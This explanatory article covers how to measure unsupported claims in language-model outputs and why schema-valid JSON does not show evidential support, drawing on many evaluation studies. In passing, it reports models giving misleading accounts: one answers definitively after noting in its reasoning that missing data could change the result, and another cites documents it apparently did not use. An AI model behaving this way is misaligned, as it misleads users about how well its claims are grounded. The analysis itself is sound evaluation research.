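# Measuring unsupported claims in language-model outputs: why a valid format does not show that a claim is backed by evidence

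## What is an unsupported claim, and how is it measured?

An unsupported claim is a statement in a language model's output that the stated evidence does not fully support. It may still be true. Language models are programs that generate text, and developers often use them as parts of larger software systems. A model may read invoices and fill a database, or read medical papers and pass the findings to another program. For such work, developers ask for a structured record, with named fields and fixed types, instead of free prose. Software can check mechanically that a record has the right fields, but finding out whether evidence supports the statements in those fields requires a separate measurement.

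Most such records use JSON, a plain-text notation for basic data types such as objects, lists, numbers and strings. A schema is a machine-readable description of a record's fields, types and permitted values. Developers usually write schemas in a language called JSON Schema. An output is schema-valid if it parses as JSON and meets every rule of its schema. Constrained decoding can ensure this by blocking schema-breaking tokens as the model generates. The program that checks an output against its schema, called a validator, has no access to the source document. The draft internet standard *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026) forbids validation rules that depend on anything besides the schema and the input. JSON Schema's official introduction, *What is a schema?*, therefore advises developers of complex formats to expect two phases of checking, one structural and one semantic.

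The two phases can give very different results. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting records from supplied documents. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4 met the schema 99.97% of the time, but only about 82.5% of its values exactly matched the reference answers. Not every mismatch is an unsupported claim, because exact matching gives "United States" a score of zero when the reference answer is "American".

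### The trial record, an invented example

Suppose a source text describes a drug trial in three sentences. Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

- S1: The trial enrolled 240 adults with high blood pressure.
- S2: Systolic pressure fell by an average of 6 mmHg among patients taking the drug.
- S3: Twelve patients left early.

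A developer gives a model this text and asks for the main finding. The model returns:

```json
{
  "finding": "The drug lowers systolic blood pressure by 6 mmHg and is well tolerated",
  "population": "adults",
  "evidence": "S2",
  "certainty": "high"
}
```

The schema requires these four fields, all strings. It restricts "evidence" to S1, S2 or S3, and "certainty" to low, moderate or high. The record meets every rule, so it is schema-valid. It also passes a pointer check, a mechanical test that a cited identifier exists and is well formed, because the source has a sentence S2. Neither result shows that S2 supports the claim. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026), a proposed specification for records that carry their evidence, distinguishes whether a source is present from whether it supports a particular statement.

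In the trial record, the word "lowers" implies that the drug caused the fall in blood pressure. S2 gives a fall among patients taking the drug, but the source mentions no comparison group, such as patients on a placebo. Their pressure might have fallen anyway, since people who enter a trial because of a high reading tend to have a lower one next time. The source therefore supports the 6 mmHg figure but not the causal claim.

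The tolerability claim has even less support. S3 reports that twelve participants, one in twenty of those enrolled, left early, but it gives no reasons. Side effects could explain anywhere from none to all of these departures. The population is also too broad, because "adults" includes people with normal blood pressure, whom the trial did not enrol. No sentence in the source grades the strength of the result, and a single uncontrolled average would be weak grounds for calling the certainty "high".

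### Claims, evidence and the four verdicts

A claim is a statement in a model's output that evidence could show to be true or false. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, similarly limit claims to statements that someone could verify objectively, which excludes opinions and most recommendations. Evidence is the text or data someone uses to judge the claim.

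Four verdicts cover the possible relations between a claim and the evidence. "Fully supported" means that the evidence backs every part of the claim. "Partly supported" means that it backs some parts, or a narrower version. "Not addressed" means that the evidence leaves the matter open, and "contradicted" means that it conflicts with the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same scale for answers to clinical questions. "Not addressed" is easy to underuse, because evidence can be on the right topic without settling the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) has a separate label, "no address", for this case. S3 is an example, since it concerns patients leaving the trial, which sounds relevant to tolerability but does not settle the question.

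The trial record contains four claims if "high" counts as a claim about the strength of the evidence. Whether each claim is judged to be supported depends partly on how much of the source counts as evidence.

| Claim | Evidence: S1 to S3 | Evidence: S2 only |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers systolic blood pressure by 6 mmHg | Partly supported | Partly supported |
| The drug is well tolerated | Not addressed | Not addressed |
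| The result applies to adults | Partly supported | Not addressed |
| The certainty of the finding is high | Not addressed | Not addressed |

None of the four claims is fully supported, so all four are unsupported, though none is contradicted. If a record said "no patient left early", that claim would be contradicted. If it said "the trial enrolled 240 adults with high blood pressure", that claim would be fully supported.

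Only one verdict differs between the two columns, but in practice the choice of evidence can matter far more. Zhang and colleagues first judged each claim against only the quotations the model had attached to it, and found that 37.1% of the claims from one model, Claude Opus 5, were fully supported. When they looked for better quotations in the guideline sections the model had read, the figure rose to 85.1% for the same answers. The first figure measures how well a reader can verify a claim from the attached quotation, and the second measures how much of the answer has a basis somewhere in the material. A report that gave either figure without saying which evidence was used would mislead readers.

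An unsupported claim can still be true. The drug, for instance, may in fact be well tolerated. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot test of how models handle questions that their supplied knowledge only partly covers, counts an added claim as unsupported even when it is true. Its rules also treat a strengthened statement as a new claim, for instance when "may" becomes "will" or "most" becomes "all". Under that rule, a model that changes "fell among patients taking the drug" to "the drug lowers" has added a claim, however natural the change sounds. A claim can also be false despite having full support, if its source is wrong.

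### Where the method comes from

The now common way of measuring support in free text goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked models for short biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each), and labelled every fact as supported or not supported by Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts with support:

FActScore of a response = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts in the response

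A model's score is its average over all responses except those in which it declined to answer. The version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 58.3%. Splitting sentences matters because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, which a single verdict per sentence would hide.

Min and colleagues also defined support relative to a named source rather than a single global truth. Their labels show why this matters. They examined 30 facts from the search engine Perplexity that annotators had marked as not supported. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia directly conflicted with the fact. In seven more, they inferred the error from an absence, such as a film that does not appear on an actress's page. Most of those would probably be "not addressed" on the four-verdict scale. Three were mistakes by the annotators. In one, the fact that Zamfir Arbore worked for the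 newspaper *Românul* was in Wikipedia, but on the newspaper's page rather than Arbore's.

FActScore measures precision, the share of the items a method produces that are right. It does not measure recall, the share of the items the method should have produced that it actually produced. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. The score also rests on the assumptions that support is beyond debate, all facts matter equally and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies meet these conditions reasonably well, but the trial record does not, because a wrong causal claim about a drug matters more than a loosely worded description of the population.

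### The stages, and the error each can add

Researchers in automated fact-checking often divide the work into claim extraction, evidence retrieval and verification, as in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026). A structured record also needs two format checks before these stages and a calculation after them. The six stages are then to parse the record, validate it, extract claims, find evidence, judge support and compute a rate.

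Parsing turns the raw output into data. A missing bracket can make parsing fail, and a correct answer is then lost. *ClaimDB* (2026), a test of claims against large databases, re-ran a question when a model without guaranteed formatting broke the expected schema, so that a formatting error would not count as a reasoning error.

A loose schema can accept nonsense, and a strict one can reject a correct number because it is written as the string "42". The larger danger is that format failures distort the measurement of content. Singh and colleagues set all content scores to zero for any record that fails the schema. On text, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B scored 69.3% for correct values, against 83.0% for the leader, GLM-4.7. Most of that gap came from format, because only 85.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's records passed the schema, against 97.2% for GLM-4.7. Dividing each score by its pass rate gives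 roughly 81% and 85% among valid records.

Claim extraction turns the output into a list of statements that someone can check. An extractor can drop a claim, invent one, or remove context that the claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extraction methods and found that between 89.1% and 99.2% of the extracted claims followed from the original text. Omissions are harder to notice, because if the extractor misses a claim such as "and is well tolerated", that claim is never checked. *GANDR* (2026), a system that audits legal answers, reports good agreement with two law-trained annotators on which claims deserve attention, but the annotators saw only the claims the system had extracted, so the comparison could not reveal omissions. *EAVer* (2026) addresses this by scoring extraction separately, with precision and recall against a reference list of claims.

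The next step is the search for evidence, where the typical error is failing to find evidence that exists. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced known evidence through a fact-checking system. The system delivered complete evidence for 65 of 66 claims when it searched a small store of hand-picked sentences, and for 54 when it searched all of Wikipedia. A claim whose evidence was missed usually looks unsupported, because the final verdict does not show whether the evidence was absent or not found.

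A verifier, which can be any program or model, then takes the claim and its evidence and returns a verdict. A judge is a verifier that is a prompted general-purpose language model. Judges make mistakes even when given the right evidence. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system retrieved a sentence that plainly refutes this. The judge's written reasoning concluded "refuted", but its verdict field contained "supported". A safety rule then found no supporting passage behind the verdict and changed it to "not enough information". The judge's reply was a schema-valid record with a wrong value, which is the same kind of error the judge was being used to measure.

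Verifiers can also be too strict. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, examined 150 verifier errors. In 55.3% of them, the verifier had the right passage but did not mark the claim as supported because of a fine detail. In another 36.0%, the search had missed the relevant passage. Both kinds of error inflate the count of unsupported claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a human audit. Where two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of one automatic method's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A raw count of unsupported claims from such a verifier is therefore probably too high.

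The last stage is to calculate the unsupported-claim rate, which is the share of evaluated claims that are unsupported. Choices at this stage can make the result misleading even if the earlier work was careful. For the trial record, judged against S1 to S3, the rate is four out of four, or 100%. Splitting the first claim into "systolic pressure fell by an average of 6 mmHg among patients taking the drug", which S2 fully supports, and "the drug caused the fall", which the source does not address, changes the rate to four out of five, or 80%. Counting only contradicted claims as failures lowers it to zero. The calculation also needs a rule for claims without a verdict. Ozturk and Aydiner require a system to record a missing measurement as missing, with a reason, and never as a zero. Otherwise, a verifier that crashes on the hardest claims can make a model's claims look better supported than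 they are.

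## When is the evidence for a claim sufficient?

An unsupported-claim rate is a count of individual verdicts, so two rates are comparable only if the evaluators reached those verdicts by the same rule. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, a specification for auditing experiments with AI agents, give a precise definition to start from. Evidence is sufficient for a claim if any two possible courses of events that would leave the same evidence also agree on whether the claim is true. In symbols, for all τ₁ and τ₂:

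φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are possible courses of events, φ gives the evidence each would leave, and c gives the claim's truth value.

The claim that the drug lowers blood pressure fails this test, because S1 to S3 could read exactly the same whether the drug or something else caused the fall in the trial.

A long log can also lack the evidence needed to settle a claim. Zhu and Chang applied their definition to simulated sales between a buyer and a seller, with twelve kinds of claim about the sales and the experiments, such as how much the buyer gained. A transcript and the outcome were not enough to settle any of the twelve, because they left out facts such as the buyer's private valuation of the goods. Zhu and Chang's own record format, which they designed around these claims, was enough to settle all twelve.

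### A rule for a single claim

Nobody can list every possible course of events behind a sentence of ordinary prose. A more practical rule has three steps.

1. Fix the evidence, by naming the exact text or data against which to judge the claim.
2. List every point the claim makes, including points that hang on one word, such as "lowers" or "all".
3. For each point, look for support that agrees with the claim in entity, quantity, time, scope, strength and polarity.

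A claim's scope is the people or cases it covers. Its strength is how firm it is and what kind of link it asserts, such as causation or mere association. Its polarity is whether it affirms or denies something. If the evidence conflicts with any point, the claim is contradicted, because a claim with one false part is false. Otherwise, the verdict depends on whether the evidence supports all, some or none of the points.

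For "the drug lowers systolic blood pressure by 6 mmHg", judged against S1 to S3, the comparison looks like this:

| Aspect | Claim | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | The drug, systolic pressure | The same | Yes |
| Quantity | 6 mmHg | An average of 6 mmHg | Yes, if the claim means the average |
| Time | "Lowers", a general effect | "Fell", during one trial | No |
| Scope | Anyone who takes the drug | Trial patients with high blood pressure | No |
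| Strength | The drug causes the fall | The fall occurred among patients taking it | No |
| Polarity | A fall | A fall | Yes |

The claim is therefore partly supported. The verdicts on the record's other claims also stay the same. "Adults" fails only on scope, and the source contains nothing to compare with "well tolerated" or "high".

Several recent evaluations check a similar list. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), which concerns claims that AI systems draw from experimental data, has annotators compare each claim with the evidence on direction, numbers, variables, groups and scope. They penalise claims that present an association as a cause or ignore important negative results. Under the second rule, one sentence that agrees with a claim is not enough if another sentence in the same evidence undercuts the claim.

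*CoVer* (2026), a method for verifying claims when sources conflict, rejects passages that merely repeat a claim or rumour, a case that the comparison above could miss. A news item reporting that "the manufacturer says the drug is well tolerated" includes the claim's wording but supports only the statement that the manufacturer says so. *CoVer* then labels any claim that fails this check as refuted, which merges "not addressed" with "contradicted", even though a claim backed only by a rumour may still be true.

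Whether a claim is stronger than its evidence is hard to judge with a yes or no. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which compares claims in research papers with the papers' own evidence, scores overstatement from 0 to 1. Calculating a rate of overstated claims from such scores requires a cut-off, and readers need to know what it is.

The border between "partly supported" and "contradicted" also needs a convention. In one example, *Peerify* labels a reviewer's claim that a method outperforms all baselines (the rival methods in the comparison) as partially supported, because the paper shows that it beats most but not all of them. Under the rule above, the claim is contradicted, because the paper shows that "all" is false. Both labels count as unsupported, so the choice does not affect the unsupported-claim rate, but it could considerably change a count of contradictions.

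### Four bodies of evidence

In the first step of the rule, an evaluator can choose to judge a claim against the quotation shown beside it, the whole cited document, everything the model was given (including other documents, tool results and the user's message), or the world at large.

Suppose the claim in the trial record had instead been: "The trial enrolled 240 adults with high blood pressure, and none left because of side effects." Its displayed quotation is S2. The model had also received a second document, a note saying that all twelve patients who left early did so because they were moving house. Years later, an inspection finds that the note was wrong and that three of the twelve left because the drug had made them faint.

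| Body of evidence | Relevant content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed quotation | S2, on the fall in blood pressure | Not addressed |
| Cited document | S1 confirms the enrolment, S3 gives no reasons for leaving | Partly supported |
| Everything the model was given | The note explains all twelve departures | Fully supported |
| The world at large | The inspection found three departures due to side effects | Contradicted |

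Each verdict is correct given its evidence. A reader checking the claim on the screen needs the first verdict. A developer who wants to know whether the model makes things up needs the third, since the model could not have known about the inspection. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the last. Zhang and colleagues found a gap between two of these bodies of evidence, the attached quotations and the sections a model had read.

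Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that much of the confusion over "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false or baseless statements, comes from not stating this choice. In their example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The answer contradicts the passage but is true in the real world. They ask evaluators to state what they judge truth against, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. If the model in the trial example had received both the note and the inspection report, the verdict would depend on which one took priority.

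Their definition of hallucination is narrower than "unsupported claim". An output hallucinates only if the chosen reference shows that at least one of its claims is false, so claims whose truth is unknown do not count. By this definition, the original trial record contains no hallucination when judged against S1 to S3, although all four of its claims are unsupported.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no evaluator can check a claim against the whole world. They recommend a bounded and versioned substitute, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. In practice, a claim judged against "the world" is judged against a large collection of documents, and a newer version of the collection may reverse the verdict.

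### Support and truth

Accuracy is a poor measure of support because an unsupported claim can be true. A test that compares answers with an answer key marks a lucky guess as correct. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) presents an experiment that separates lucky answers from supported ones.

In each task, a model received a small table of five candidates and had to name the one that qualified, using an exact JSON format. One relevant entry was "NOT_SUPPLIED", which the instructions defined as unknown, not false. The model could make one tool call to look up the entry, and it could also answer "not established". To judge support, a program computed the correct answer under every permitted value of the missing entry, without using the true value. If those answers differed, the visible evidence was insufficient and any definite answer was unsupported. In effect, the program applied Zhu and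 Chang's definition in a setting small enough to try every possibility.

In one setup of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 33 of 512 first responses (6.4%) ended in an unsupported claim. All 33 were in the required JSON format, which allowed the model to decline. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that a missing entry could change the result, then treated the entry as a "no" and answered anyway.

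In a separate experiment with 64 tasks, the model gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by accident. Because accuracy counts the accidental answers as correct, the model scored 54 out of 64 for accuracy but only 43 for support. The near-even split between right and wrong guesses probably reflects the design, which pairs each prompt with one hidden value that makes the answer right and another that makes it wrong. Lucky guesses could be far more or less common in other settings. When the program supplied the missing entry in the 21 unsupported cases, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones.

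The tasks were artificial, so these counts do not estimate how often models guess in real use. Results also differed sharply between setups. Gemma 4, a model from Google, looked up the missing entry in all 512 of its first responses and made no unsupported claims.

### Support and causal use

A source can support a claim even if the model didn't use it to produce the claim. If the blood-pressure trial were famous, a model might have learned the 6 mmHg figure in training. It could then write the figure without using S2 and cite S2 anyway, and the citation would pass any check of whether S2 supports the claim.

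Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement. They use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees. For example, a model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a document that says so. The output looks the same whether the model took the answer from the document or remembered it.

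Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer questions from documents and cite them. They took short phrases for which the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added each phrase to a different document, without adding any facts about it, and asked the question again. When the phrase was added to a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The share rose to 57% for relevant documents that the model had not cited before, and to 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

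Wallat and colleagues' experiment shows that the model they tested often cited a document merely because it contained the right words. It does not support their broader conclusion that models post-rationalise up to 57% of citations. That figure is the share of planted documents that the model cited, and the rate may differ for ordinary citations. The model could also have read the answer in the genuine source, which was still among its documents, and then carelessly added a second citation.

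*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a more direct test, which replaces a value throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and repeats the question. For the trial record, that would mean changing 6 mmHg to 9 mmHg in S2. If the model now answers 9, it used the passage, and if it still answers 6, it relied on memory. The test discards answers that contain both values or neither. One weakness is that a model might use a passage that agrees with its memory but disregard one that doesn't. Wallat and colleagues' conditions allow for this, since a model that cites faithfully may still fall back on memory when the document is altered.

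Van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that inputs and outputs alone cannot reveal whether a citation is faithful, so they examined a model's internal state. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, simple questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied parts of the internal state from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. One important signal was a match between a name in the document and the same name in the question, such as "Uganda". The internal state at the answer word was not among the most decisive signals. Amplifying the components involved restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers.

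So whether this model cites a source seems partly separate from how it produces the answer. The experiment does not show that the answers came from memory, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced them. They also studied only one small model, mostly on short factual questions.

Someone who only wants to verify a claim needs a source that supports it and can ignore whether the model relied on that source. This reliance matters more to a developer who plans to update the documents, because a figure the model takes from memory may stay the same after the document changes.

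### How much inference is allowed?

Researchers disagree about how much reasoning may lie between the evidence and the claim. The strictest standard is entailment, which means that the claim must be true if the evidence is true. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) uses this standard, and its annotators accept a statement only if the source unambiguously contains it or explicitly entails it. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) adds the label "implied" for a conclusion that is a plausible next step but needs a link that the premise does not provide. On that scale, S2 might imply, but does not entail, that the drug lowers blood pressure.

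*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes the "attributable to identified sources" standard, which relies on a listener's judgement. A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". For example, if a source gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968, it supports the claim that he was 25 at the time of the release, even though it never gives his age.

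In the paper's next example, which is harder to judge, a source lists three *Lord of the Rings* films with running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions.

Rashkin and colleagues gave annotators stricter instructions than the definition suggests. Annotators could not make assumptions beyond the text, and they had to reject the whole output if it changed even slight details or if any part was unsupported. Five people judged each example, and the majority decided. The standard does not cover the quality of the source, which needs a separate measure.

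Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, object that sorting claims into supported and unsupported hides differences that matter to readers. They asked four commercial systems for the revenue of a fictional company whose report gave "total revenue" of $847.2 million. One system repeated the figure exactly, another wrote "over $847 million", and another called the figure "revenue". All of these answers would count as supported, but the last deserves a closer look because it assumes that revenue and total revenue are the same. Sarkar and colleagues propose that evaluators also record the kind of support, such as quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction or support that depends on an extra assumption.

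They acknowledge that the last category could cover most cases meant for the others, because almost any inference can be described as resting on an unstated assumption. Even "an animal sat on the mat" follows from "the cat sat on the mat" only if a cat is an animal. Nobody has yet tested whether annotators can apply the proposed taxonomy consistently.

Evaluators can accept this objection and still calculate a rate from the four verdicts, noting beside each claim what the reader has to add. For "One in twenty patients left early", the reader only has to divide 12 by 240. For "The drug lowers blood pressure", the reader has to assume that pressure would otherwise have stayed the same, which a doctor could reasonably refuse to accept. Under a policy that permits arithmetic and ordinary word meanings but no causal assumptions, only the first claim would count as supported. Evaluators should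 settle on the policy before they see any results, because a more lenient one lowers the unsupported-claim rate even if the model hasn't changed.

### Claims without an agreed verdict

Even with a written rule, careful people will disagree about some claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined how such cases distort comparisons between verifiers. It assembled 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each with a statement, a document and a label. Four large models judged every item. People inspected an item if a model disagreed with its label and three further model-based checks found no fault in the model's reasoning. Of the 344 items inspected, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong on the other 68.

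Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and split the collection into 1,590 items with a clear answer (ClearFacts) and 159 ambiguous ones (GrayFacts). This changed the ranking of verifiers. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to check claims, had ranked second on the original collection, just ahead of OpenAI's o1. On ClearFacts, o1 ranked second and MiniCheck fifth.

The selection method may account for part of this change. People inspected only items where at least one of the four large models disagreed with the label, so a wrong label stayed in place if all four agreed with it. This method probably favours verifiers that resemble those four models. It also helps explain why o1 scored only 9.4 out of 100 on GrayFacts, measured against the original labels. Agreement between models is more informative because it does not depend on the labels. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed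 on 85.3% of ClearFacts but on only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

The ambiguous and mislabelled items together made up about 16% of the collection. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks, partly because they had already removed the roughly 42% of examples whose statements a model had judged ambiguous or unverifiable. The share of problem cases in unfiltered model output could well be higher.

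An evaluator could have prevented much of the ambiguity by making some choices in advance. In 38% of the GrayFacts items, the main problem was missing context, such as a document that did not give the full name used in the statement. In 30%, the wording had more than one reading. "Well tolerated" has this problem too, since it sets no limit on how many patients may have side effects. Another 20% depended on background knowledge, such as whether the reader knows that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Numerical precision was the problem in 10%, such as whether "1000.3" supports "1000". A written convention can settle most questions of rounding and many of background knowledge. For claims that remain in dispute, an evaluator can report the unsupported-claim rate twice, once counting them as supported and once as unsupported.

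## What does schema validity guarantee?

Two correctly written validators should give the same result when they check a record against its schema, because every rule is explicit, whereas careful people can disagree about whether a source supports a claim. For the trial record, the validator parses the text as JSON, then checks the four fields, their types and the permitted values of two of them.

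### How constrained decoding works

A validator checks a finished record, whereas constrained decoding applies the rules while the model is still writing. Models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how to restrict that choice. Applied to a schema, the procedure is:

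1. Before generation starts, software converts the schema into a grammar, a formal description of every text the schema permits.
2. At each step, a parser works out which tokens could follow the text so far without breaking the grammar.
3. The software gives every other token a probability of zero, usually by setting its score to minus infinity.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, picks a token and returns to step 2.

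If A is the set of permitted tokens and p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, the new probability of each permitted token is:

p′(t) = p(t) ÷ (sum of p(u) over all u in A)

Suppose the model has reached the "certainty" field of the trial record. It gives a probability of 50% to "strong", 30% to "high", 15% to "moderate" and 5% to "low", and each word is one token. The schema does not permit "strong", so the software removes it and rescales the other three to 60%, 30% and 10%. "High" is still twice as likely as "moderate", so the constraint has added no information about which of the permitted words is right.

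*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) describes several tools that represent the rules in different forms. Outlines precomputes an index of which tokens may come next. XGrammar compiles the grammar into a pushdown automaton, a simple machine with a memory that can track which brackets are still open. Enforcing the rules now adds little time. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that a JSON constraint slowed generation on two models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

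The guarantee can fail, for example when a model reaches its length limit before it closes the last bracket. Štulc and Drchal ran 255,312 constrained generations with their own method, and the guarantee failed in about 56 of them (0.022%). In each failure, a model that reasons before answering either used up its token allowance or never finished reasoning. Commercial services can be less dependable. When Singh and colleagues asked providers to enforce the schema on questions about meeting transcripts, the share of valid records rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4.

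### Why the source cannot change the verdict

A validator takes two inputs, a record r and a schema σ. A judgement of support takes the record and the evidence e:

validity = V(r, σ)

support = S(r, e)

Because e does not appear in V, changing the evidence cannot change the validator's result if the record and the schema stay the same. If someone edited S2 so that systolic pressure rose by 6 mmHg, the record's main claim would go from partly supported to contradicted, but the record would still be schema-valid. It would remain valid even if someone deleted the source. By Zhu and Chang's definition, then, a passed check is not sufficient evidence that a record has support, because the validator passes the same record whether or not the evidence supports it.

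This argument assumes that the record stays the same when the source changes. In practice, a model given a different source writes a different record, so validity could still be indirectly informative about the evidence. For instance, if models broke the format more often when their evidence was poor, a drop in validity would be a useful warning.

Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested how format and success change when the evidence gets worse. The experiment used 60 cases based on complaints to a US consumer finance regulator. Each case had a clean version of the evidence and three degraded versions: one compressed so that it lost details, one with required parts missing and one with conflicting information added. For each version, the model GLM-5.2 made a decision, audited that decision and then handled any escalation.

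More outputs had the required structure when the evidence was damaged than when it was clean. This was true in all nine comparisons (three kinds of damage at three stages), although the three increases for incomplete evidence could be due to chance. At the decision stage, 51% of outputs had the required structure with clean evidence, compared with 85% with compressed, 58% with incomplete and 79% with conflicting evidence. Meanwhile, Rahman's measure of success fell from between 42% and 52% to zero.

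The fall to zero does not show that the outputs made more unsupported claims. An output counted as successful only if it had the right structure and the model gave a positive verdict in the "validity_judgment" field, so a model that correctly identified poor evidence could score zero. The model does seem to have detected the damage, because every well-formed audit of degraded evidence reported it.

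The format result is more reliable because it does not depend on the model's assessment of its own work. However, it comes from one run of one model, and validity had a lot of room to rise because it started low. At least in this system, a higher rate of valid outputs did not indicate better evidence.

### Can a schema be built from the source?

A developer can make the schema's rules depend on the source. The trial schema already does this in its "evidence" field, so a valid record cannot cite S9 if the source has no sentence S9.

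*Executable Schema Contracts* (2026) applies the same idea to databases and other data sources. The system lists every field of a source in a catalogue, gives each one an identifier and lets the model refer only to those identifiers. It flags any other reference for repair. This rules out invented fields, but the model can still pick the wrong real one, such as the billing date in place of the delivery date.

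*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* introduces grammars that change with each input. In one example, the model must identify "DC" in the sentence "There are two types of electricity: DC and AC", and the grammar permits only names from a list of candidates. The right answer is "Direct current", but if the list also included "Washington, D.C.", the grammar would accept that answer too.

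Štulc and Drchal's method is even stricter. The model must reproduce the whole input and put tags around the passages it selects, while the software tracks its position and blocks any departure from the original. (A grammar fixed in advance cannot require this, because it does not contain the input.) Every selected passage is therefore a verbatim quotation from a known place in the input. The remaining errors are in which passages the model selects. In one of the six test sets, which consists of questions about legal texts, half the questions have no answer in the text supplied. Any passage the model selects for those questions is a wrong answer, even though it is quoted exactly.

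Numbers have the same problem. Suppose the trial schema had a field for the fall in blood pressure and permitted only the numbers in the source: 240, 6 and 12. It would reject a fall of 9 mmHg but accept a fall of 12 mmHg, even though 12 is the number of patients who left early.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) gives realistic cases from a test in which four models turned 300 restaurant customers' requests into structured orders. With the provider enforcing the schema, every order was schema-valid, but the share that was exactly right was 81.3% for GPT-OSS 120B, 36.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 30.7% for Qwen3 30B and 2.0% for Gemma 2 2B. The scoring was deliberately strict, so leaving out a default size counted as a failure, but many errors were serious. Gemma wrongly accepted 41.7% of all the test orders when it should have refused them or asked a question.

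Listing the menu in the schema would prevent some of these errors. One customer asked for a classic burger with pineapple, which the restaurant did not offer, and Qwen3 accepted the order. A list of permitted extras would have prevented that. Another customer asked for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", and got two with avocado. Listing the menu would not have prevented this error, because every value in the order was on the menu.

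JSON Schema also has conditional rules, which can restrict one field based on another. Another customer said "No dairy for me" and asked for cheese sauce on fries, and Qwen3 accepted that order too. A conditional rule could reject any order that lists both a dairy restriction and cheese sauce. But if the model left out the restriction, the order would pass, because the validator has no access to what the customer said.

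In the extreme case, a developer could permit only the number 6 in the blood-pressure field. A valid record would then have the right number, but only because someone had already read S2 and decided what it supports. The schema would store the result of that check on the evidence, and the result would go out of date if the source changed.

### The four combinations

An output can be valid, supported, both or neither. Suppose a schema requires its only field, "enrolled", to be a number, and the evidence, S1, gives an enrolment of 240 adults. The value 240 is valid and supported, while 300 is valid but unsupported. Putting either number in quotation marks makes it text, which the schema does not permit, so "240" is supported but invalid, and "300" is neither supported nor valid.

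| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Schema-valid** | `{"enrolled": 240}` | `{"enrolled": 420}` |
| **Invalid** | `{"enrolled": "240"}` | `{"enrolled": "420"}` |

A validator accepts both records in the top row, even though one has the wrong number, and rejects both in the bottom row, even though one has the right number. The valid but unsupported record is usually the most harmful, because other software will act on it. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) describes a model that was asked to schedule a 30-minute meeting and produced a valid calendar entry with the right date, time, person and topic, but a length of 180 minutes. Ray recommends reporting the wrong-valid-schema rate, which is the share of all outputs that are schema-valid but wrong.

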